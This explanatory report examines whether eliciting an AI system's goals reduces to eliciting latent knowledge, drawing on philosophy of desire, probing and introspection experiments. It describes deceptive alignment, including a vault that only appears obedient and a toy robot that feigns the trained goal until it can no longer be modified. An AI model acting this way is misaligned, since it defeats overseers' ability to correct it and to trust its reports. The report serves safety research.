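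The SmartVault could represent "the diamond is on its pedestal" as a belief or as a goal. If a robber steals the diamond, a vault that believes this should stop believing it, while a vault that has it as a goal should keep the goal and start shutting doors. This creates a difficulty for ELK, because a direct translator reports what the predictor represents as true. A goal is neither true nor false, because it doesn't describe how things are. The translator could report the goal only if the vault also had a belief about it, such as "I am trying to keep the diamond on its pedestal".

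The gap is serious for anyone who accepts the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988), states it as the view that only desire moves us, and that we are disposed to do what we believe will serve our desires. On this view, an agent with beliefs but no desires would never be moved to do one thing rather than another, so a complete list of a system's beliefs about the world would leave out what motivates it to act.

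Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and some of their theories suit the reduction better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most favour a theory based on action. A more careful version of this theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A system can have such a disposition without containing any statement of it. A rival theory, which may go back to Socrates, holds that to desire something is to believe that it is good, in which case goals would be beliefs. A more recent theory identifies desires with the representations that drive learning from reward. Applied strictly, it implies that a finished network that no longer learns from reward has no desires, even if it consistently acts to protect a vault.

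### What interpretability research has looked for

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. The proposition is the same in both cases, so a tool that detected only the proposition could not tell the two systems apart.

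Chalmers observes that researchers already work on reading propositional attitudes from AI systems, under various names, but have paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and, sometimes, knowledge. The methods he reviews explain why. In probing, for example, researchers train a small classifier to read a fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to work out which squares held black tiles. When they altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network's moves suited the altered board, which is good evidence that the network represents the board. But the researchers had to know the true state of the board to train the probes, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the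 goals are.

Another method finds where a language model stores a fact and edits it. After researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The edit changed something like a belief about where the tower is, but not whatever leads the model to give travel advice.

Chalmers draws a distinction from theories of mental content that helps explain the difficulty. Some theories hold that an internal state represents whatever it carries *information* about, so a state that reliably occurs when a cat is in view represents cats. Others hold that what a state represents depends on its *use*, meaning what it leads the system to do. Probes mainly detect information, but desire is usually explained in terms of use. Roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing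 about if its beliefs were true. To identify a state as a goal, then, researchers have to find out what it does, not just what it correlates with.

Chalmers proposes a tool called thought logging that would cover both goals and beliefs. It would take the full details of an AI system's computation as input and produce a running list of the system's attitudes, each labelled by kind. In his chess example, the log first records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects the work to take decades. Thought logging is more ambitious than ELK because it has to identify the kind of each attitude as well as its content.

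A method for eliciting goals would also have to deal with attitudes that are not active. Chalmers notes that a person believes Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode such standing attitudes, while activations would encode those active at a given moment. A current plan is likely to show up in the activations, but a learned final goal may remain inactive in the weights for long periods. A reporter that reads activations might miss the goal until some situation activates it.

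### A goal outside the predictor

In the original SmartVault design that Christiano and colleagues describe, the goal is in the search, which chooses actions by looking for highly rated forecasts. A reporter would miss the goal because it draws only on the predictor, which contributes nothing but forecasts to the choice of actions.

Suppose that a saboteur, out of sight of the cameras, reverses the search so that it looks for the *lowest* rating. The vault will start to pick plans after which the camera shows an empty pedestal. Now suppose we ask the reporter about the same plan before and after the sabotage. The predictor computes its internal state from the footage and the actions alone, and neither has changed, so its state is the same. The reporter computes its answer from that state and the question, so its answer is the same too. But the vault's goal has changed, so if the question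 is "What is the vault trying to achieve?", at least one of the answers must be wrong, even if the reporter gives perfect answers about the diamond.

A plan can be evidence of the goal of whoever chose it. One that ends with the doors opening for a man with an empty bag suggests that whoever chose it wants the diamond gone. But during the search the predictor evaluates many plans that nobody will carry out, so it has no basis for treating a plan as one the vault has chosen. Even a chosen plan may not reveal the goal, because a vault that protects the diamond may pick the same plan as one that protects its picture.

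Attaching a second reporter to the model that predicts ratings would not solve the problem. This model has learned that people would rate one video highly and another poorly. These are predictions about people that should change if they turn out to be wrong, so they have the direction of fit of beliefs. The saboteur left them intact. They serve as a goal only because the search uses them to choose, and the reversed search uses the same predictions to make the opposite choice.

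A solution to ELK would therefore not answer every question about this vault's goals, so eliciting goals does not fully reduce to eliciting latent knowledge in the system ARC used to introduce the problem. This matters little in practice for the vault, because engineers wrote its search and can look up what it does. It matters a lot when training produces a single network in which nobody has identified which parts are the search and which are the world model.

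### Stored goals and goals that point into the world model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses networks of this kind. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

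If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-objective" for the objective that network uses, which this report calls a learned final goal. They distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. They add that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, though it may be only to behave like a bottle cap.

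By this definition an optimiser always represents its goal, but the representation is part of the search, and the network can use it to compare plans without having any belief about it. Where the content of the goal is stored therefore matters for ELK. Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways a network could take in the objective its developers train it on. Training may build the objective into the network's own goal. The network may instead learn about the objective as it learns about anything else in its surroundings, while its own goal remains different. Or training may change the network's goal so that it "points to" the description of the objective in the network's world model.

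Suppose that the developers reward a vault for doing what its owner wants:

| Kind of vault | Where it represents what the owner wants | What it pursues | What its world model would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | In the standard its search applies | What the owner wants | Possibly nothing on the subject |
| Pointing goal | In the world model, where its search looks it up | What the owner wants, as the vault understands it | What the owner wants, as the vault understands it |
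| Deceptive | In the world model, where it looks up how to appear obedient | Something else | What the owner wants, as the vault understands it |

The vault with a pointing goal and the deceptive vault could contain the same description of the owner's wishes, so a reporter that translated this description would give the same answer for both. The owner could not tell from the description alone which vault they had bought, though the deceptive vault's beliefs about its own deception might still distinguish it.

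Elicitation would still help with a pointing goal. If the owner knew from another source that the vault's goal pointed to "what the owner wants", a reporter could reveal what the vault believed the owner wanted, which might turn out to be a good picture. ELK would identify the content of the goal, but the owner would need other evidence that the vault was pursuing it.

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which the easiest representation to find is misleading. Developers train a robot to reach corner A of a small grid, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its objective, and it will have reached B only once. It does better by its own standard if it goes to A twice and then to B three times. Anyone who read its planned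 moves during the first two runs would find a route to A.

It is unclear how often training would produce each arrangement. In an analysis they call speculative, Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network that stores its goal needs a full description of the objective from the start, whereas a pointing or deceptive network can get part of that description from its environment. Pressure towards simple networks would therefore favour pointing and deceptive networks. Pressure towards fast computation would favour a stored goal, because the network doesn't have to spend time working out what the objective is.

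### Lewis's result against desire as belief

If wanting something were the same as believing it to be good, a reporter could find a system's goals by asking which outcomes it believed to be good. Lewis argued in 1988 that even a weaker claim, the *desire-as-belief thesis*, is inconsistent with standard decision theory. Under this thesis, a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Lewis gave a simpler proof in 1996.

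Let A be the proposition that the diamond will move to the basement tonight. The vault assigns a probability of 1/2 to A and 1/2 to the proposition that A is good, and it treats the two as independent. On a scale of desire from 0 to 1, the thesis implies that the vault desires A to degree 1/2.

The vault then learns from a reliable source that at least one of the two propositions is true. This excludes the case in which A is false and not good, and the other three cases become more probable in equal measure:

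| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and not good | 1/4 | 0 |

A is good in two of the three remaining cases, so the probability that A is good has risen to 2/3. If the thesis is right, the vault's desire for A must also have risen to 2/3.

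In the decision theory that Lewis used, which Richard Jeffrey developed, it can't have. How desirable A is depends on the different ways in which A could be true:

V(A) = Σ P(*w* | A) × *u*(*w*)

Here each *w* is a complete way the world could be, *u*(*w*) is how much the agent values it, and P(*w* | A) is how probable it is if A is true. The message excluded only a case in which A is false. The cases in which A is true are still equally probable, and the vault values complete outcomes as it did before, so V(A) is still 1/2. The thesis, which held before the message, therefore fails after it. Williams (2010) points out in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that this happens whenever all four cases have some probability to begin with.

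Several philosophers, including Price (1989) in *Defending desire-as-belief*, have tried to rescue the thesis by stating it differently. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004), in its account of Lewis's proof, describes a version that matches the desire for A to the probability that A is good *given that A is true*. In the example, A is good in one of the two equally probable cases in which it is true, so this conditional probability is 1/2 both before and after the message, and the match still holds. In a related proposal, *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) holds that a rational person desires things to the degree that they are expected to be good, and that this is consistent with decision theory.

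Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, attack a premise of Lewis's proof. Lewis assumes that learning that A is true does not change how much an agent desires A. Together with the thesis, this implies that A and "A is good" are always independent, but the message makes them dependent. After the vault hears it, learning that A is true would lower the probability that A is good from 2/3 back to 1/2. Bradley and List think it unsurprising that an agent in this position would change how much it desires A on learning that A is true, so Lewis's premise is implausible in exactly the cases where his proof needs it.

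They also show that the thesis and Lewis's premise are consistent if an agent keeps its opinions about facts independent of its opinions about values, and learns only facts. The message in the example mixes facts and values, so it does not meet this condition. Williams similarly doubts that an agent could coherently learn every proposition as its only new information.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis's premise contradicts the standard form of Jeffrey's own theory, in which a proposition's desirability moves towards neutral as the agent becomes certain of it, because what the agent already knows is no longer news. But the paper also gives a separate counterexample to the simple thesis that equates desire with belief, and to every version of it with only two levels of goodness. More complex versions survive, with many levels of goodness and value propositions whose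 content is not fixed. Lewis's proof is therefore disputed, but the simple thesis still faces the counterexample.

An agent can still have true beliefs *about* its desires. Throughout the example, the vault could be certain that it desires A to degree 1/2, and it would be right both before and after the message. This belief has strength 1 and the desire has strength 1/2, but the two need not match. Lewis's result rules out one way of turning a desire into a belief, but it does not show that a reporter could never find a correct belief about a desire.

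The replies to Lewis do little to help an overseer. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* treats the thesis as a requirement of rationality, not a description of ordinary people's minds, and a given network might not meet that requirement even if it is correct. The philosopher J. David Velleman questions whether agents must see value in whatever they pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar puzzle about rats, which seem to want to escape cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. A vault might protect the picture without judging that pictures are good, and might have accurate beliefs about what people consider good without acting on them. Asking it what is good would then reveal its knowledge of ethics, not its goal.

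### A map of the goal square

A recent experiment on a language model might seem to show that researchers can read a goal in much the same way as a fact. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to move to the goal square one step at a time. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it reasoned, and again after it reasoned, just before it moved.

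They then trained a probe to predict what was in each square of the maze: the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor, or padding that made small mazes the same size as large ones. Using activations from before the reasoning, a small neural network probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. It found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the maze, but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best prediction of the goal's location was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest mazes.

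Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

The decoded maps also helped explain mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the maze had matched the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise map of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

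These results show that the model represents where the goal square is, but "goal" here is the name of a kind of square. The prompt marked it on the map, and the probe learned to find it the same way it learned to find walls. A model instructed to *avoid* the goal square, or only to describe the maze, would also need to represent its location. One way to distinguish what the model is trying to do from what it represents about the maze would be to keep the maze the same, change the instruction, and see which part of the decoded information changes.

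Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary tests of whether the model uses the information by editing its activations as if the agent or the goal were somewhere else. Editing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had been successful had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they edited all the layers, and only at the part of the prompt containing the maze or immediately before the model's answer. In Chalmers's terms, the probes found information about the goal square, but the experiment has not established that this information guides the model.

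After the reasoning, the location of the goal also became harder to decode, and the overall accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the maze towards the choice of action. This would make sense for an agent that has worked out what to do, but a reporter reading the model just before it acts might then recover more about the next step than about the destination.

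The planned moves are closer to a goal than the map is, because they concern what the model will do, but they don't include the reason for doing it. Hubinger and colleagues' robot also plans a route to corner A, and decoding that route perfectly with a probe would provide no information about corner B.

In some mazes, the model seemed drawn to a key it had no use for. When the key was needed to open a door, the model always collected it and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the instruction in the prompt was competing with an association from training, since collecting keys usually helps in games. The map probe had no label for keys, and even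 with one it would have shown only where the key was, not that the model was drawn to it.

The experiment therefore recovered a map and part of a current plan. The only goal it recovered was the instructed goal, which the experimenters had written into the prompt.

### What a system needs in order to predict itself

A defender of the reduction can accept that goals and beliefs are different states but argue that a capable system has to forecast its own actions, so it will have beliefs about its goals. The saboteur example shows what this reply adds, because the original predictor receives the actions as input and never has to forecast them, but a vault that consists of a single network may have to.

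Suppose the saboteur reverses this vault's goal, so that tomorrow the doors will be open and the pedestal empty. If the network still forecasts closed doors, it will be wrong, so for its forecasts to stay accurate, its internal state must have changed along with its goal. A network that reliably predicts its own actions must therefore carry information about any feature of its goal that affects those actions. The argument that a reporter could not detect the reversal does not apply in this case.

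This reply is good and doesn't depend on any view about what desires are, but it shows only that the network has the information, not what form the information takes. The network might represent "I am trying to get rid of the diamond", which a direct translator could put into words. It might instead represent only a timetable, such as the doors opening at two and the lights going off at three, or predict its own behavior through the kind of self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suspected in their models. A reporter could then state that the doors will open, but someone would still have to infer the aim behind it.

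Hubinger and colleagues mention another way a system could learn about its goal, though they think it might require a much more advanced system. It could ask why it is the kind of thing it is, and notice that it is well designed to achieve something. But it would then learn what training selected it for, which may not be what it pursues. They draw the same contrast for people, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes. People who learn this do not usually conclude that passing on their genes is what they want, and some decide not to have children.

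The self-prediction reply works better for some kinds of goal than for others. It is strongest for the current plan, because a network can't predict tomorrow's actions well without representing much of the plan's content. An instructed goal is already stated in the text, so the model can know it without self-prediction. Self-prediction still adds information that the text can't provide about whether the model will follow the instruction.

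The reply also helps with behavioural goals, because a network that predicts itself would probably represent a regularity such as the doors always ending up shut. A reporter could then give the guard's description without implying that the vault wants its doors shut.

For a learned final goal, the reply holds only for situations in which the system predicts its own behavior. In ordinary operation, the vault's AI may never have to predict what it would do if the diamond were gone but the screen still showed it. Developers could ask for that prediction, but they could not check it against the AI's behavior without putting the AI in that situation or a convincing imitation of it.

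## Experiments on whether models can report the preferences behind their choices

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models can describe what drives their own choices. Typically they train a preference into a model without putting it into words, check that the model acts on it, and then ask the model about it. Because the researchers chose the preference, they know the right answer.

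### Preferences that training never states

Jan Betley and colleagues used this method in their 2025 experiments, mentioned earlier, on models that took risks or wrote insecure code. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one such model could state "The code I write is insecure". *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which describes training an added component to make models report planted behaviour, calls the ability unreliable without this training. The test is also coarse, because a model asked whether it likes risk has few possible answers and can give the right one for poor reasons.

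Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They took two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and had them choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and for each attribute the character had a hidden attribute weight, drawn at random between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option *o* with the higher score:

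U(*o*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *o*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i*, and *o*ᵢ is how much of that attribute the option has, on a common scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area, and the condos are otherwise equal. A small condo with high ceilings (0.9 for height, 0.2 for area) scores 72 − 12 = 60. A large one with low ceilings (0.3 for height, 0.8 for area) scores 24 − 48 = −24, so Macbeth chooses the small one.

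Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The examples gave the options and the choice but never the attribute weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The researchers used these choices to estimate the attribute weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the researchers presented the same kind of decision and asked the models to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

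The weights had to be random because ordinary preferences are easy to guess. Most buyers like space, so a model could correctly report that it favours large condos without knowing anything about itself. Macbeth, however, was as likely to dislike space as to like it. Keeping the conversations separate removed another shortcut, since a model could not look back at its choices and infer the weights from them. As a further check, the researchers asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

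| What the correlation compares | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices and the assigned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The original model's reports and the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The trained model's reports and its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports and choices for native weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

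The models clearly had information that the original models lacked, though their reports were rough. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for a little under a third of the variation in the weights. To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the right answers for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose to about 0.75, close to the highest that researchers have measured in people, about 0.80.

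The last two rows concern *native* weights, the ones a model uses for characters that were not in its training. When it chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, it has to rely on its own assumptions about what he would like. Training on the random characters also improved the models' reports of their native weights, so they had learned more than a list of answers. But common sense is again a possible explanation. A model may pick the cheaper cereal because most people would, and report a high weight on price for the same reason.

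Controlling for this kind of general knowledge can make a large difference. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations of conduct such as lying under pressure and giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, and asked the models to predict how often they would behave this way in different situations. Predictions based on a description of the situation correlated at only 0.04 with actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.28 with their own behaviour. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies. The models also predicted less harmful conduct for themselves than for AI agents in general.

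This is consistent with the result with random weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained in each preference with 50 examples that all expressed it, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies that had emerged from ordinary training. An overseer who asks about a system's goals is usually asking about tendencies that emerged from ordinary training too.

### Choices that run ahead of reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the random-weights experiment on models whose internals they could inspect, using five sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the network's layers. All five sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. In the 4 and 8 billion parameter models, the reports ended up negatively correlated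 with the choices, so they tended to describe the opposite of what the model preferred. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation for this.

They then tuned the training settings of the largest model and tracked it during training. At checkpoint 1000, early in training, its choices already correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included self-reports.

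To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the model's 64 layers and tracked when its choices and reports stopped following the assigned weights. In the later checkpoint, the effect appeared five to six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that the model already had machinery for putting information into words, but that this machinery can use a preference only if it is stored early enough in the network.

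A second experiment tested this idea by controlling where a model could store its preferences. With adapters on all 40 layers, a 14-billion-parameter model had learned to choose well but not to report its preferences accurately. When Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training adapters on only later layers did not help, and in some versions the reports were negatively correlated with the choices. The improvement therefore depended on which layers had adapters, not just on how many did.

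The researchers also looked for a sign of accurate reporting that an overseer could detect without understanding the report. They trained another small adapter on each of the early and late checkpoints, using the same data about one new character. This produced 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the late checkpoint reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 meant the patterns matched, and 0 meant they were unrelated.

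The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both reporting and choosing. Inaccurate reporters also relied most on layer 38 when reporting, but they relied most on the later layer 49 when choosing. In another test, the researchers switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

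The method distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones because the two sets of scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues regard high similarity as good evidence of accurate reporting, but low similarity as only weak evidence against it. This seriously limits the method's use for someone who has only one model to check. When they compared characters within one model, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.2.

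The main result for the reduction is that a preference can govern a model's choices before the model can report it. A SmartVault might consistently protect the picture of the diamond and still give a useless answer about what it was protecting. This weakens the inference from "the system represents what it is planning for" to "its self-model includes its aims". ELK would not have to rely on the vault's own answers, and a reporter that could read layer 49 might find what those answers left out. But the reporter would be reading something the network uses to choose, which may not be a belief that a direct translator could report.

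Two further results complicate this. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same model reason before answering, its reports did not show the early collapse in accuracy. The model may have inferred the weights from imagined choices, though the experiment did not test this. If so, it had to reason to identify its preference, and a reporter that read its state beforehand could miss it. Google's Gemma-4 models did not show the delay either. Their reports either improved along with their choices or stayed poor throughout. Some versions still showed a gap between the two, choosing well but reporting badly.

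The same gap can appear with a simple rule. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the model to list what it would use and then what it would avoid, it named even fewer of the five than before training. It was much better at saying what it would put in a particular dish. From those answers, Agarwal could predict whether it would leave out each ingredient with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% from base rates alone. In this small experiment on one model, the system could forecast its actions better than it could state the rule behind them.

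### A preference that belongs to Macbeth

The preferences in these experiments differ from the goals that worry overseers. They consist of five attribute weights in a simple sum, and researchers instilled them with thousands of examples. Every weight affected the choices that the models learned to copy, so getting one wrong would have raised the loss. The vault's training does not distinguish between protecting the diamond and protecting the picture in this way.

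The preferences also belonged to fictitious characters. Both studies told the models that their job was to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of other people, and a single network learned 100 sets of preferences, many of them in conflict. It may simply have learned a belief about what Macbeth prefers. If new records showed that he had always hated high ceilings, the model should correct its view of him, as the detective in Anscombe's example should correct his list. If it is only a belief, an accurate report elicits that belief but does not address the model's own aim, which is to choose as Macbeth would.

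The prompt asks the model how heavily *it* weighted each attribute, and the answer describes something that determines the model's output. But the answer may not reveal the model's own preferences, just as a personal shopper could describe a client's tastes in as much detail without revealing the shopper's own. The experiments by Betley and colleagues are closer to the goal problem in this respect, because the tendency to take risks belonged to the model itself, though a tendency may be only a behavioural goal.

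### Recalling a preference or consulting it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection, based on two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A report must depend on internal states and not just on cues in the input, and it must come from a representation *about* another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They consider the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field and think it deals well with the first condition. The second remains open because training may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth cares a lot about ceilings" alongside whatever makes the choices, and the model may recall that fact when asked. Plunkett and colleagues also say they did not test whether their models were introspecting.

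Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. When an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, the experimenter's action may have changed the report directly, without acting through the state. They note that Betley and colleagues had already raised this possibility about their own results, since the same training data could have separately caused the behaviour and the model's description of it.

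*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that training a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, is enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that adding a single fixed pattern to the activations can reproduce the full behavioural effect. A pattern that pushed a network towards risk in general might make it both choose risky options and call itself a risk-taker, even if neither depended on the other.

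Someone who only wants to know the vault's current goal doesn't need to know where the vault's answer came from. If the vault reports that it is protecting the picture, and this is true, the owner can act on the report. ELK doesn't require introspection either. If the network stores and uses a belief about its own goal, that belief is latent knowledge, and a direct translator should report it whether the network formed it by observing its own workings or picked it up as a side effect of training.

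If further training shifted the vault's goal from the diamond to the picture but left the stored sentence "I protect the diamond" unchanged, even perfect elicitation would give the owner the old answer. A report that depended on the goal itself would change with it. Morris and Plunkett make a similar point about unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply a stored fact for every circumstance in which a model might act differently.

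Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show that a model's reports about its internal signals can be accurate without depending on those signals. They trained small language models to report signals such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. The reports were very accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced a signal with a different value while the model was running, the reports did not follow the change in many parts of the network. The models had learned to infer the signal's usual value from other information that accompanied it. When the researchers included altered values in the training, the reports followed the signal much better and also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

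A neuron is a convenient target because researchers can set its value exactly. Nobody knows how to replace a goal without changing the rest of the network. Morris and Plunkett regard this lack of precision as the main limit on such tests. The similarity measure from Atkinson and colleagues avoids part of this problem. If the same parts of a network produce both the choice and the report, the report is less likely to be a separate stored fact.

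Singh and colleagues' second condition seems less important to an overseer. They mention the bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes, and doubt that calling it a representation of temperature adds much. Either way, someone reading a thermometer only needs the strip to bend reliably. Likewise, the owner needs the vault's answer to change whenever its goal does, even if nothing in the vault represents the goal as a goal.

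### Altering a model's activations and asking what changed

Another group of experiments tests this kind of dependence directly, by changing a model's internal activations and asking whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To isolate a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it read a request to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the resulting pattern to them on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

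To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it might have learned the concept from reading its own answer. It also had to identify the thought. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength of injection. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make it lose track of the question or produce garbled text.

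Morris and Plunkett at first thought this experiment avoided the bypass, because a pattern for dust is unrelated to the idea of being injected. A reader then pointed out that the pattern might incline the model to talk about dust, and that answering "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey tried a version in which the model could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it did not need to say yes to talk about dust. The detection rate was still 18%.

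Singh and colleagues tested another explanation, that the models notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classed these trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers added an answer option for interference through the text, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, so his result may involve more than noticing something unusual.

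Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to goals, because it concerns what a model meant to say. He put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had intended it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to use its earlier activations to judge what it intended. The injection also led it to claim an intention it had not formed itself.

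Results from smaller models are much more negative. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight freely available models of up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question and asked it whether anything had changed, then asked the same thing in sham runs with no alteration. Ferrara measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting as half. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5.

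In two of the models, simple probes on the activations nevertheless detected whether Ferrara had altered the computation, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75%. Probes at the last layer before the answer made no errors on new examples. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence in it when its computation had been altered. This confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

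*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments that injected a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where its answer formed. Yet the model reported the injected state no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

None of these injected states is a goal, and a model that fails to notice a strange pattern in its activations might still know what it is trying to do. The experiments are more informative about method, because they show that a model's failure to report information is poor evidence that it lacks that information, which is the situation ELK is meant to deal with. They also show that training can sometimes get the model to report it. Ferrara fine-tuned one of the models on 800 examples, which he could label because he had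 made the alterations himself. In a test with new alterations, the model then correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

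## Where training labels come from in the two problems

Ferrara created the right answers himself when he made his alterations, but developers who train a reporter can rarely do the same. Labels are scarce for questions about both the diamond and goals, but for different reasons.

In the diamond problem, labels are scarcer the harder a scene is to follow. People can confidently label a robbery in full view but not a plan that nobody understands, so the reporter has to generalise from easy scenes to hard ones. But someone who found out everything that happened in a hard scene could label it too.

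To label harder scenes, Christiano and colleagues consider asking the person who operated the vault. Developers could also use AI assistants to speed up science, so that people understand more of what the vault does. Even if the assistants were honest, people might not catch up, because training a network may be a more efficient way to learn about the world than any research people can follow. Still, any understanding people gain would let them label more scenes correctly.

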